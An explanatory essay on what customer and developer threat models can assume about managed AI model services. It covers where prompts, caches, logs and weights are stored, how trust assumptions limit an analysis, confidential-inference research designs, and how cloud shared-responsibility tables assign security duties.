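# Trusting the Host: What Threat Models Can Assume About Hosted AI Model Weights and Storage in Managed Cloud Services

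## Managed model services and what the customer cannot see

A managed model service is a cloud service that runs an AI model for customers, who reach it only through an interface. Examples include Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Vertex AI (now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform). A customer's software sends text, called a prompt, and gets text back. The service produces this text with a large language model, a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from its model weights. These weights are billions of numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

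Customers use these services largely to avoid buying and running very expensive machines, but they cannot see the provider internals, meaning the provider's hardware, software, staff access, storage and keys. A hospital that sends patient letters to a model this way has to reason about systems it cannot inspect. Security teams do this with a threat model, a structured account of what they want to protect, who might attack it and how, and what would stop the attack.

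### Two companies or three

The customer is the organisation that builds on the service and sends it data. The host operates the machines that run the model. The developer trained the model and owns its weights. If a hospital uses Google's Gemini models on Google's cloud, Google is both host and developer. If it uses Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the host and Anthropic is the developer. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that the developer cannot access.

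The name on the bill does not settle who the host is. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* between them describe four ways to get Claude through a cloud company:

| Route | Who runs the model | Whose machines | Who handles sign-in and billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, but possibly others for workspaces created before September 18, 2026 | AWS |
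| Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft |

When AWS (2026) launched Claude Platform on AWS in May, it told customers that their data would be processed outside the AWS security boundary. Microsoft hosts Claude in Foundry on its Azure cloud, yet Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Anthropic as the data processor, which in privacy law is the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. Customers therefore can't tell from an Azure invoice which companies handle their prompts. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in Foundry without making prompts available to OpenAI, but Anthropic does handle prompts sent to Claude in the same portal.

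Changing models can also change the host. According to Anthropic's list, only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available on Azure machines, and the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer who upgrades from an Azure-hosted Opus model to Fable therefore moves its data to another company's machines, though it is still billed through Azure.

Microsoft also sells managed compute, which puts a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that the customer is responsible for managing that infrastructure. The customer can therefore see much more than in the other arrangements this section describes.

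### One request, step by step

Suppose the hospital's software asks Claude on Bedrock to summarise a discharge letter. The software first assembles the prompt, perhaps adding records it has looked up, and opens an encrypted connection. The hospital controls and can observe all of this.

Next, AWS checks the application's identity by comparing its credentials with permissions that the hospital has set. The hospital sees any refusal, and AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains how to switch on an audit trail of the calls. On Claude Platform on AWS, an AWS gateway handles this step, then issues a signed token and forwards it to Anthropic, which handles the later steps.

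The request now reaches the service endpoint, the web address where the host's side begins. The customer chooses the address, and often a region, and receives an identifier for the request. Customers using Claude in Foundry receive two, and Anthropic asks them to give both to support staff, who need them to trace a request across Anthropic's and Azure's systems. Other companies can also handle the request at this point. When a customer sends a request to OpenAI's US or EU address, a service from the network company Cloudflare decrypts it within the chosen region. Choosing a region does not always determine where the model runs. Under a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process a prompt in any geography where it has deployed the model.

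Safety classifiers are filters that score the prompt, and later the reply, for harmful content. The customer can set thresholds for some of them and can see when one blocks a request, but it can see much less of the detectors that the host or developer runs to catch misuse. For Claude on Azure machines, Anthropic keeps any retained prompts and replies on Azure but stores the classifier scores for that text on its own systems elsewhere.

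Input that passes the filters goes to an accelerator, a specialised chip whose memory holds the weights. Whoever runs the model controls this step completely, and the customer can observe only the reply and how long it took. The customer's log names a model, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that Bedrock fills in every field of a log entry except for optional tags that the caller supplies. The entry could therefore look exactly the same if somebody had loaded the wrong weights, or a cheaper compressed version of the right ones.

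While the model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results, called key-value tensors, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Hosts save these tensors in a cache. If a later request begins with exactly the same text, the service loads the saved tensors instead of computing them again. OpenAI says the cache does not hold the tokens themselves. The host controls the cache, though in some services the customer can turn it off. A prompt whose beginning is already in the cache gets a faster answer, so caching can be detected from outside. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used such timing differences to study services and found evidence about one OpenAI model's internal design, which OpenAI had not made public.

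The hospital receives the reply through the endpoint. If it has turned on logging, it also receives log entries with the time, the caller, the prompt, the reply and the token counts. AWS leaves this logging off by default, and it covers only calls through the `bedrock-runtime` address. Calls through Bedrock's other address, `bedrock-mantle`, are not logged this way, so a team that switches to it can lose its record without noticing. The host also keeps its own operational logs, which the customer cannot read.

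Finally, the host may keep a copy of the exchange in a retention store to look for abuse. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives a retention limit of 30 days for all traffic, with an exemption until the end of 2026 for customers in one program. The customer has only partial control over this step, through a retention mode in its account that determines which models it may call. It can read that setting but cannot inspect the store. Similarly, customers whom Microsoft has approved to turn this storage off can look up an attribute called "ContentLogging", which Microsoft sets to false when the storage is off. The attribute is useful evidence of the configuration, but it does not let customers check what is stored on the disks.

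### What the service stores

The request touched several data stores, and a few more sit behind them. These stores hold different data under different rules, so a threat model that represents them all as a single "cloud storage" box will be inaccurate for some of them.

| Layer | What it holds | What the customer can typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored base weights | The developer's model, on disk | Nothing |
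| Weights in memory | The same numbers, loaded on accelerators | Send prompts and judge the replies |
| Fine-tuned weights | A version of the model trained further on the customer's examples | Use and delete it |
| Caches | Key-value tensors computed from prompts | Sometimes switch them off |
| Prompt and output logs | Requests, replies and saved conversations | Configure, read and delete its own |
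| Abuse-review store | Prompts and replies kept to detect misuse | Sometimes opt out |
| Backups | Spare copies of other layers | Little or nothing |
| Encryption keys | The secrets that unlock stored copies | Control some of them, where the host allows it |

Fine-tuned weights are hard to classify as either model or data because they may reproduce parts of the examples used to fine-tune them. A customer cannot download a fine-tuned model from Foundry's serverless service, though Microsoft reserves the model for that customer's use and offers a second layer of encryption under a key the customer manages. Encryption on disk offers limited protection because Microsoft describes fine-tuned models as encrypted at rest when they are not deployed, and a model must be deployed to be used.

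Customers seem most likely to forget about caches. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Gemini models keep cached data in memory by default, and that some models move the overflow to durable storage when memory runs out. Google deletes both within 24 hours. Customer-managed keys do not work for the durable cache, so a hospital that uses its own key to encrypt data at rest leaves this cache uncovered until it turns durable caching off. On Azure, Microsoft typically clears in-memory caches after five to ten minutes of inactivity, but an extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours. Cached data may remain even under zero data retention, a setting or contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after the request. OpenAI lists its main chat endpoint as eligible for zero data retention but notes that encrypted tensors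 may stay on the local storage of its GPU machines for up to 24 hours.

Customers can also add data to the log layer by accident. According to Google Cloud, Google's Interactions API saves prompts, replies and conversation state unless the request sets `store` to false.

A defender should consider confidentiality, integrity and tenant isolation when assessing each layer. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the contents without permission, and it matters at every layer. Integrity means that the contents are what they should be, so for weights it means that the model is the right one and has not been altered. Tenant isolation means that one customer cannot reach another's data or models. It matters a great deal for caches, because they carry data over from one request to the next. Google Cloud describes limiting the sharing of a cache to a single project, and Microsoft describes limiting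 it to a single subscription.

Deletion means that data is gone when the host says it is, which may be later than the customer expects. OpenAI, for example, removes objects belonging to its Assistants interface from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them. Location means that data stays in an agreed place. Hosts differ on this even for the same kind of store, such as copies retained for abuse detection. When AWS sends a Bedrock request to another region for processing, it stores any copies it retains in that region, whereas Microsoft stores them in the customer's chosen geography wherever the processing happened. Availability means that the service works when the customer needs it. These properties can conflict, because a backup improves availability but adds another copy to delete.

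### Trust boundaries and the trust that remains

The usual first step in a threat model is a data-flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and the data moving between them. A trust boundary is a line on that diagram where data passes to a party with different control or privileges. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives service interfaces and virtual machines as examples, and recommends that designers verify the caller and validate the data whenever a call crosses a boundary. In the hospital's diagram, the most important trust boundary runs through the service endpoint. The classifiers, accelerators, caches and retention store lie beyond it, and some threat models leave that side out of scope.

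After drawing the line between its system and the provider's, a customer still has to believe things about the provider's side. A trust assumption is a statement about another party's system that a security argument depends on and that the defender cannot fully check. One assumption that Microsoft tells designers to validate is "We assume that cloud computing services are inherently trustworthy." This is close to useless, since no finding short of a disaster would count against it. "AWS deletes retained prompts within 30 days" is much better because it names the company, the data and the time limit. An auditor could look for evidence of the deletion, although the hospital still cannot watch it happen.

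One way to reach such assumptions is to start from the data. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) defines its method as a form of risk assessment that models attack and defence for selected data within a system. The guide is a draft from the US standards agency NIST, which had not finalised it as of January 2025 but planned to. The approach suits managed services because a customer knows far more about its own letters than about the host's machines, and can at least ask where each letter goes.

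Residual trust is the set of trust assumptions a defender still needs after applying every available control and check, which can reduce it but not eliminate it. For example, AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes software for running models that removes any technical means for AWS operators to reach customer data. A customer who relies on that design no longer has to trust each operator, but still has to trust that AWS built it as described. Google Cloud concedes that its own trust-reducing controls also leave some trust in place, but argues that trusting a specific technology is still very different from "just trust us". That seems right, mainly because a specific technology gives outsiders something to examine.

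### The customer and the developer as defenders

Two kinds of organisation write threat models about the same host, and they worry about different layers. The customer worries mainly about its data, and then about the model's integrity, since an altered model could produce bad summaries that look good. The customer does not own the base weights and might not be harmed at all if they were stolen.

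A developer whose weights sit in another company's data centre mainly fears that they will be stolen. A thief with a full copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers, prices or terms of use, and the developer has no way to get the copy back. A customer that loses confidence in a host can limit its loss by sending no more data, but a developer has usually handed over all of its weights on the first day.

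NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes one design for both defenders, the model developer and the data owner, on systems whose hardware reports what software it is running. The developer ships encrypted weights and sets a policy for who may run them, and a separate authority releases the keys only to software that matches the policy. The data owner controls which inputs go in. Neither side needs unrestricted access to the other's source code.

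Without such hardware, protecting one defender can keep the other from seeing what it needs to see. The closed accounts on Bedrock stop Anthropic from reading the hospital's letters, but also from seeing what happens to its weights there. Detecting misuse conflicts more openly with confidentiality, because someone has to keep prompts in order to review them. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS conducts human review of some models' traffic because the developers require it as a condition of access. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that such requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve.

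## How threat models place provider internals out of scope

The hospital's threat model has to stop somewhere, and the service endpoint is the obvious place. Teams often record this boundary by writing that the provider's internals are "out of scope", but a reader can't tell from that phrase whether the team trusts the host, has accepted a risk or never thought about the matter.

### One box in a diagram

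*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats four questions that the security expert Adam Shostack uses to describe the process: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team has done well enough. The data-flow diagram answers the first question, so the team is unlikely to consider what can go wrong with anything missing from the diagram.

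These diagrams use only five kinds of element, which Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, list as processes, data stores, data flows, entities and trust boundaries. Sion, Yskout and colleagues, in *Security Threat Modeling*, argue that this simplicity makes the method easier to adopt but has significant drawbacks. Van Landuyt and Joosen note that a data store copied across several machines is hard to show without a different kind of diagram. The diagrams also have no standard symbol for how long a store keeps its contents or who holds the key to it, and a customer of a managed model service needs to know both.

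Suppose the hospital draws Amazon Bedrock as one box, with prompts going in and replies coming out. It then applies STRIDE, a widely used method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In one common form of the method, the analyst considers these threats for each element of the diagram. Because the caches, logs, abuse-review store, backups and weights are all inside one element, the analyst considers tampering once for the whole service rather than for each store. The diagram also omits the flows between those stores and the trust boundaries inside the box, such as the one between the hospital's data and that of AWS's other customers.

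The Shostack + Friends Blog discusses a similar case, in which several clients of one server want it to keep their data separate. According to the blog, once the data has crossed the boundary, "that's a matter of trust (or encryption)".

More detailed diagrams would help. However, Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020) note in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* that although the symbols' limited meaning makes the diagrams hard to reason about, enriching them endangers the simplicity that leads people to adopt them. The customer would also have to guess at much of the detail. A reasonable compromise is to draw each store that the host's documentation mentions and show the rest as one box.

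### Four meanings of "out of scope"

Van Landuyt and Joosen collected 640 assumptions that people wrote down while modelling threats to one online service, which produces documents such as invoices and payslips. Of the 96 threat models, 91 came from master's students and five from experienced practitioners. Both groups mostly used assumptions to exclude threats (58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the practitioners'). Most people didn't say they were doing this, and typically stated a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", leaving the reader to work out which threats it removed. The percentages may not hold for other systems, and five practitioners is a very small sample. But the STRIDE method tends to produce more threats than a team can handle, so people have good reason to cut the list.

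Excluding part of a system from a threat model can mean assuming that part is safe. One participant wrote "Encryption keys are stored safely", which excludes threats that begin with a stolen key. The security argument then depends on that assumption being true.

The team may instead have accepted the risk. The hospital might decide that a leak from the host's cache is unlikely and that the time saved on discharge letters justifies the risk. Someone with the authority to make that decision has to make it knowingly.

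Sometimes the team has transferred the risk by contract. One participant noted that the company had negotiated a service-level agreement with each outside provider, and concluded, "They will behave accordingly". The agreement is weak support for that conclusion, because it may entitle the customer to money after a failure but can't make leaked data secret again.

A team may also have left provider internals out of its threat model because it never considered them. CardSystems Solutions exposed details of some 40 million credit cards because it stored old transaction data where attackers could reach it. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney et al., 2008) explains that this data had become part of the company's system, but its security planning did not include it. A blanket note that the provider is out of scope hides omissions like this one, because it covers what the team forgot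 as well as what it considered.

### Stopping an analysis with a trust assumption

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anyone builds it, have a more careful way to limit a security analysis. In *Using trust assumptions with security requirements*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2005) examine arguments that a system meets a security requirement. Such an argument often depends on properties of a component that the engineer cannot verify. The engineer can extend the analysis to whatever the component depends on, but the same problem arises there. Or the engineer can write a trust assumption, which asserts that the component has the property, so that the analysis can stop there.

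In one of their examples, computers must keep running for at least eight hours after a power failure, so the engineer adds backup generators. An attacker might be able to switch these off if the manufacturer had deliberately left a way in. The engineer could investigate how the manufacturer builds generators, but will usually just record an assumption that the manufacturer can be trusted. That assumption becomes an extra premise in the security argument, and the manufacturer is left out of the analysis. The 2008 paper generalizes this to every security argument, which includes at least the trust assumption that the parts left out will do no harm.

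Haley and colleagues also separate the risk that the assumption is false, which would mean a weakness exists, from the risk that somebody can exploit that weakness. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, could secretly add a trapdoor to a login program. If a system doesn't use that login program, misplaced trust in the compiler does no harm there. Similarly, AWS keeping prompts for too long would matter little if the hospital had sent only public leaflets.

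Their case study of software for Secure Electronic Transaction, a specification for paying by card online, shows that writing assumptions down can expose those that are unjustified or false. One early assumption was that only authorised people would use the cardholder's computer. The analysts found nothing to justify it and added a passphrase. Another was that the merchant could not see the card details. This was false because the specification's message flow allowed the payment gateway to send the details back to the merchant. The analysts found the error by reading the documentation, which a customer of a managed model service can also do.

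Other assumptions remained, for example that merchants store card details securely and that their employees don't reveal them. No engineer could examine every merchant, so the analysts had to accept these assumptions without verifying them. They let the people paying for the system decide whether the risks were acceptable, and suggested that those people might question whether the product was worth building.

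### How badly might the host behave?

To write a trust assumption about a host, the defender needs a view of what the host might do. Security researchers call such a view a threat model too, but "provider model" is clearer here. There are five that matter for managed model services:

| Provider model | What the host does | What a defence has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Keeps its promises and uses data only as agreed | Nothing against the host itself |
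| Honest-but-curious | Runs the service as specified, but studies everything it can see | Hide the data |
| Malicious | Departs from the specification in any way it likes | Hide the data and check the results |
| Compromised | Means well, but somebody else controls some of its systems | The same as for a malicious host, wherever the intruder has control |
| Legally compelled | Obeys an order that may override its promises | Keep readable data out of the host's hands |

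The "honest-but-curious" model assumes that a host may read a customer's prompts but will not return false replies. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, treats both data exposure and false replies as real risks. A customer's data can escape through deliberate misuse, a breach or a legal order, and a malicious provider can return harmful answers, including ones aimed at particular users.

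The same company may need to make different assumptions about its provider at different layers. The hospital might trust AWS with billing but assume that AWS could be legally compelled to disclose stored prompts. A developer whose weights are on AWS machines should probably consider a compromised host first, since an intruder needs to succeed only once.

### What three recent papers assume

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, a system for hiding prompts and replies from a host assumed to be honest-but-curious. The customer's text stays inside a protected virtual machine that the host is not supposed to be able to read, while the weights stay outside it on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU).

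The virtual machine and the GPU have to work together without exposing the customer's text to the GPU or the model's weights to the virtual machine. If E is the customer's text in numerical form and W is a block of weights, the model needs the product EW. The virtual machine adds a random mask M and sends E + M to the GPU, which returns (E + M)W, or EW + MW. The virtual machine then subtracts MW, which it can work out from products that the GPU computed during setup. An attack recovered about 97.5% of the tokens in prompts and replies without protection, and just over 1% with Talaria.

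This procedure hides the text but doesn't check the GPU's work. If the host had loaded the wrong weights before setup, every step would still run without error, and the customer would get the wrong model's reply. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend against a malicious or compromised host. They also exclude physical attacks, supply-chain compromises, denial of service and side channels, which leak information indirectly through things like timing.

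*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. It treats the protected hardware as fully trusted and the GPU as honest-but-curious. An earlier design, Slalom, included a mathematical check that the GPU had multiplied correctly. SpliTEE uses a different kind of mask, which avoids the rounding that made Slalom somewhat less accurate. It omits the check because its designers assume that the GPU is honest. If that assumption is wrong, SpliTEE has no other protection against false results.

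Batan Arachchige and colleagues also place model stealing out of scope, meaning attacks in which a user sends enough carefully chosen prompts to work out the model's weights. That exclusion is reasonable in a paper about prompt privacy, but a developer would want to know about it. SpliTEE and Talaria both treat the host and developer as one party that already holds the weights, so neither analysis covers Anthropic's position on Bedrock, where another company holds them.

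In *Tyche*, Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat the user, the host and the model's owner as separate parties. Tyche is a small program that runs beneath all the other software on a machine and controls which memory each piece of that software can reach. In their main example, the user doesn't trust the host or the owner with prompts, the owner doesn't trust the host or the user with the weights, and the host trusts neither. They call this "full mutual distrust".

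Ghosn and colleagues assume that Tyche's host may run any hostile software, but they trust the hardware and leave physical attacks, such as reading a machine's memory chips directly, out of scope for the current version. The host owns the building and the machines, so it has the physical access such attacks require. Ghosn and colleagues also do not explicitly address side channels.

### Testing Talaria's reasons

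Huang and colleagues give three reasons for the honest-but-curious assumption. The first is that the host has an incentive to protect its customers' trust, which it would lose if any tampering were discovered. Batan Arachchige and colleagues also appeal to reputation. This argument is fairly convincing about deliberate company policy, since a large cloud company has little to gain from sabotaging a hospital's summaries. But reputation deters only what customers can discover. A host could save money by substituting a cheaper compressed model, and the hospital's log would look the same. Reputation also deters only those who would suffer from losing it. An intruder doesn't care about AWS's reputation, and a court order applies however much the company values it.

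Huang and colleagues add that confidential computing already limits what each side can do. Its tools include remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating which software is running in the protected area. This is a good reason to think the host can't easily read the protected machine, but a much weaker reason to think the GPU computes correctly, because the GPU is outside the protected area. Huang and colleagues also exclude a host that bypasses the attested software, so their argument relies on a protection without covering the case in which it fails.

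Their remaining reason is that most earlier work on confidential inference makes the same assumption. Sharing an assumption makes results easier to compare, but it isn't evidence of how hosts behave. *Tyche* shows that researchers can also assume that the host is hostile.

Huang and colleagues say that their guarantees are testable in this setting. Readers can check the algebra, and it seems to have a gap. Each mask is a combination of the rows of a fixed matrix that the host also holds. The matrix has fewer rows than columns, which stops the customer from working out the weights. But it also leaves directions in which every mask is zero, and a host could read the customer's data along those directions while following the protocol. The three attacks in the paper's tests all predate Talaria, so nobody designed them to exploit this.

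### How failures add up

Haley and colleagues treat a trust assumption as either valid or not. Probabilities help show what happens when an argument needs several trust assumptions. The figures here are invented because customers have no good data on how often such assumptions fail.

Suppose a hospital can claim that patient letters stay confidential only if five assumptions all hold. Each looks safe enough by itself, with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails that year is at most 10%, the sum of the five chances. If the failures are independent, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, and over five years it rises to about 40%.

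Haley and colleagues call this an "and" decomposition, in contrast to an "or" decomposition, in which any one of several assumptions is enough. For example, stored letters might stay secret as long as either the host's access controls or its encryption holds. If each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, which is once in 2,500 years.

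Two safeguards are unlikely to fail independently when one company operates both. An intruder who stole a senior administrator's credentials might defeat both. In the worst case, they always fail together, and the joint probability is 2%, 50 times the figure for independent failures. If only a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, the joint probability is about 0.23%, still nearly six times the independent figure.

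By contrast, shared causes lower the chance that at least one of the hospital's five assumptions fails. If all five always failed together, that chance would fall from 9.6% to 2%. The main danger of a single operator is therefore that customers overestimate its backup safeguards. A second safeguard is more useful if somebody else controls it. For instance, the hospital could remove patients' names before it sends the letters.

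### When an exclusion is legitimate

An exclusion is legitimate if the conclusion doesn't depend on it or includes it as a condition. One way to check is to ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the excluded part failed. Huang and colleagues exclude denial of service, but their confidentiality claim survives because a host that switches off its machines learns nothing about the prompts. However, they write in their abstract that prompts and responses "remain inaccessible to the cloud", without the condition that the cloud is honest. A compromised host could make that claim false. Excluding physical attacks is compatible with claiming that Tyche protects users from the host's software, but not with claiming that users needn't trust the host.

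The hospital's conclusions need the same treatment. "Nobody on the network can read letters on their way to AWS" is a claim about the connection, so it can hold even if the host is dishonest. But "Patient letters remain confidential" depends on the host's honesty, so a threat model that excludes the host doesn't support it. The hospital could defend the claim that letters remain confidential provided that AWS deletes retained copies on time and only authorised people read them before then. This version is less comforting, but the hospital can use its conditions to decide what to ask AWS about.

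No analyst can model everything a system depends on. The hospital depends on AWS, which depends on chip makers and compilers, which have dependencies of their own. Haley and colleagues agree, noting that an analyst who tried to model it all would have to consider every atom in the universe. They say analysts have to choose what to leave out, but should also argue that it is reasonable to trust what they omit. Writing a short argument about a chip maker takes far less work than investigating its factory.

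The objection is stronger against long lists, because a team could write down hundreds of trust assumptions and learn nothing useful. It seems sensible to concentrate on the ones that could change what the team does. If the chip maker had planted a flaw, the hospital would be exposed along with many other customers, and might have no better chip to switch to. If the host kept prompts longer than expected, the hospital could send less, turn off retention where the host allows it, or use another service. The retention store therefore deserves far more of the hospital's attention than the chip, even though the hospital can inspect it no better.

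## Responsibility tables and audit reports

If the hospital wants to know who deletes its retained prompts and whether they actually do it, it will probably end up with two documents. A responsibility table divides security tasks between the provider and the customer, but contains no evidence that either has done its tasks. An audit report describes how an outside examiner checked some of the provider's work, which may not include deleting prompts. Having either document is not in itself a good reason to stop thinking about provider internals.

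### Security "of" and "in" the cloud

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware, networks and the software that runs its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes their data, settings and the permissions they grant. The division depends on the service. Customers who rent a virtual machine have to patch its operating system and configure its firewall. Customers who use AWS's file storage do neither, but they still decide who may read the files and how to encrypt them.

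AWS applies the same division to controls, the security profession's word for safeguards of every kind. Customers fully inherit some controls, such as the physical protection of data centres. Others are shared, which in AWS's usage means that each side does the job separately on its own systems. AWS trains its staff, for example, and the hospital trains its own. Neither checks the other's half, though a reader could easily take "shared" to mean that both companies are looking after the same thing.

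The industry classifies cloud services by where the boundary falls. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rents out machines, software as a service (SaaS) provides a finished application, and platform as a service (PaaS) gives customers something to build their own applications on. Managed model services are mostly PaaS.

### Adapting the model to AI

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of AI into five scopes by how much of the model the customer owns. In Scope 1, the customer's staff use a public chatbot. In Scope 2, the customer buys a business application with AI features. In Scope 3, it builds an application on somebody else's model. In Scope 4, it fine-tunes a model, and in Scope 5, it trains one from scratch. The hospital that calls Claude on Bedrock is in Scope 3.

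AWS describes the matrix as a "mental model" for classifying uses, so it isn't really a table of duties. AWS's *Securing generative AI* comes closer because its diagrams colour each component by who controls it. In Scope 3, the customer controls the application and its data, while "the provider" controls the model and its training data.

Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the machines that run it, the application layer contains the software that calls the model, and the usage layer covers what people do with the result. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* explains how customers take on more tasks as they move from using a finished product such as Copilot to building on Azure's model services.

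The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an early proposal in *Generative AI* (Manral, 2023). It named two main parties, the AI service provider and the AI service user, and made the provider responsible for securing the model on a PaaS. The alliance has since replaced that proposal with a much larger catalogue, which *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* describes as mapping each control to cloud, model, orchestrated-service and application providers. Version 1.1, which *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) presents as a significant update, has a separate domain for model security. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), the alliance distinguishes model providers, which develop, train and distribute models, from cloud service providers, which supply the infrastructure that hosts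 them.

The most ambitious attempt to assign duties is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. The framework's reviewers included employees of Amazon, Anthropic and Google. It uses five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". The accountable party answers for the outcome, while a responsible party does the work and others may support it. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) gives the motive, which is that after a failure the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant, and the application team blames the model.

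### Six tasks in five tables

These schemes are easier to compare task by task. The table below also includes the scheme from Nscale, a smaller AI cloud company, because the rows in its *Shared Responsibility Model* are unusually concrete. Each column assumes a customer that builds its own application on a managed model service.

| Task | AWS | Microsoft | Manral | CoSAI | Nscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
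| Protect base weights | "The provider" | Microsoft, as part of the platform | Provider | No row names weights | Nscale |
| Protect fine-tuned weights | Customer, though AWS stores them | Tuning is shared; protection unassigned | Unassigned | Developer accountable for fine-tuning; protection unassigned | No row |
| Retain and delete prompts | Unassigned | Customer, as part of managing its data | Unassigned | For agent logs, customer sets the policy and host supplies the controls | Customer |
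| Choose the model version | Customer chooses the model | Customer chooses the model | Unassigned | Customer chooses the model; developer documents versions | Nscale handles updates |
| Filter harmful content | Provider and customer | Microsoft and customer | Provider and customer | Developer accountable, customer responsible | No row |
| Give notice of incidents | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned | Host | "Shared" |

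Most of the tables assign responsibility for base weights to the provider, but on Bedrock "provider" could mean AWS or Anthropic. In one post, AWS writes that when a customer uses a model as a service, "your model provider" should check that nobody has modified it, and also advises customers to verify whether their "model hosting provider" checks integrity. AWS keeps the Bedrock copy of Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot access, so only AWS can check that copy.

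CoSAI separates these roles better. It expects whoever serves the model to check its integrity when it loads and while it runs, but it doesn't settle who must prevent theft of the weights. Model theft comes up in a sample prompt for having an AI system work out who owns that risk.

*An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, by the consultant Chuvala, tries to name the party responsible for each part of a Claude deployment. It makes Anthropic accountable for "secure model storage" in every arrangement, which on Bedrock would include disks Anthropic cannot reach. It also classes Bedrock as IaaS, whereas CoSAI lists it as PaaS. Under CoSAI's IaaS arrangement, the customer runs the operating system, the model-serving software and the monitoring, so a hospital that copied the IaaS label could become responsible for machines it can't log into. Chuvala's own table avoids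 this by assigning the platform to AWS.

Responsibility for fine-tuned weights is harder to assign. AWS says the customer controls the fine-tuned model and tells customers to restrict access to its files, but Bedrock stores those files in a bucket that AWS controls. The customer can encrypt them with its own key, and anyone calling the model then also needs permission to use that key. This gives the hospital good control over access by its own staff and applications, but AWS still runs the storage and the machines that load the decrypted weights. CoSAI makes the model's developer accountable for fine-tuning. If the hospital fine-tuned another company's model on Bedrock, that company would be accountable for the fine-tuned model even though it was never allowed to see the letters used to train it.

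Microsoft describes tuning as a shared responsibility in one paragraph and lists fine-tuning among customers' responsibilities in another. Both could be true if Microsoft secures the tuning service and the customer chooses the training examples. A customer would have to guess this, and still wouldn't know who is responsible if the finished weights leak.

Nscale lists "Input / output data retention & privacy" among the controls that customers configure, supply or operate. The hospital can decide what to send and how long to keep its own copies, but only Nscale can delete text from Nscale's disks. CoSAI is more realistic about agent logs, because it has the customer decide how long to keep them and requires the platform provider to offer the settings. None of the five tables has a row for copies that a host keeps for its own purposes, such as abuse review.

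Choosing a model is also different from controlling its version. AWS describes models as versioned and static after release, so a hospital that has tested one version should be able to rely on it while it remains available. CoSAI expects developers to document changes. But none of the tables assigns the decision to retire an old version, and retiring it could force the hospital to repeat its clinical tests at short notice.

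Two parties usually operate safety filters. AWS explains that customers can add their own filters but usually can't change those that come with the model. If the built-in filters block anatomical terms that an application needs, which could happen at a hospital, AWS suggests considering a fine-tuned or self-trained model instead.

The most worrying gap concerns notice of incidents. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for responding to incidents in the service and customers responsible for those on their own side, but it does not mention telling customers about incidents in the service. Nscale's "Shared" label does not specify who must tell whom, or how soon. CoSAI does make platform providers responsible for notifying customers. Law and contracts may fill the gap. Under the EU's data protection law, for instance, a company that processes personal data for another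 must report a breach of that data without undue delay. However, a thief could copy a developer's weights without touching personal data.

### Does CoSAI keep its own rule?

CoSAI's matrix of service types doesn't fit its rule about one accountable party. Many cells are marked "Shared". In the IaaS column, the customer has "full accountability" for the platform layer, while the provider's entry means that it "owns and operates" the same layer. Presumably each entry covers only one party's part of the layer, but the definitions don't explain this. CoSAI's list of evidence also lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers, including the platform.

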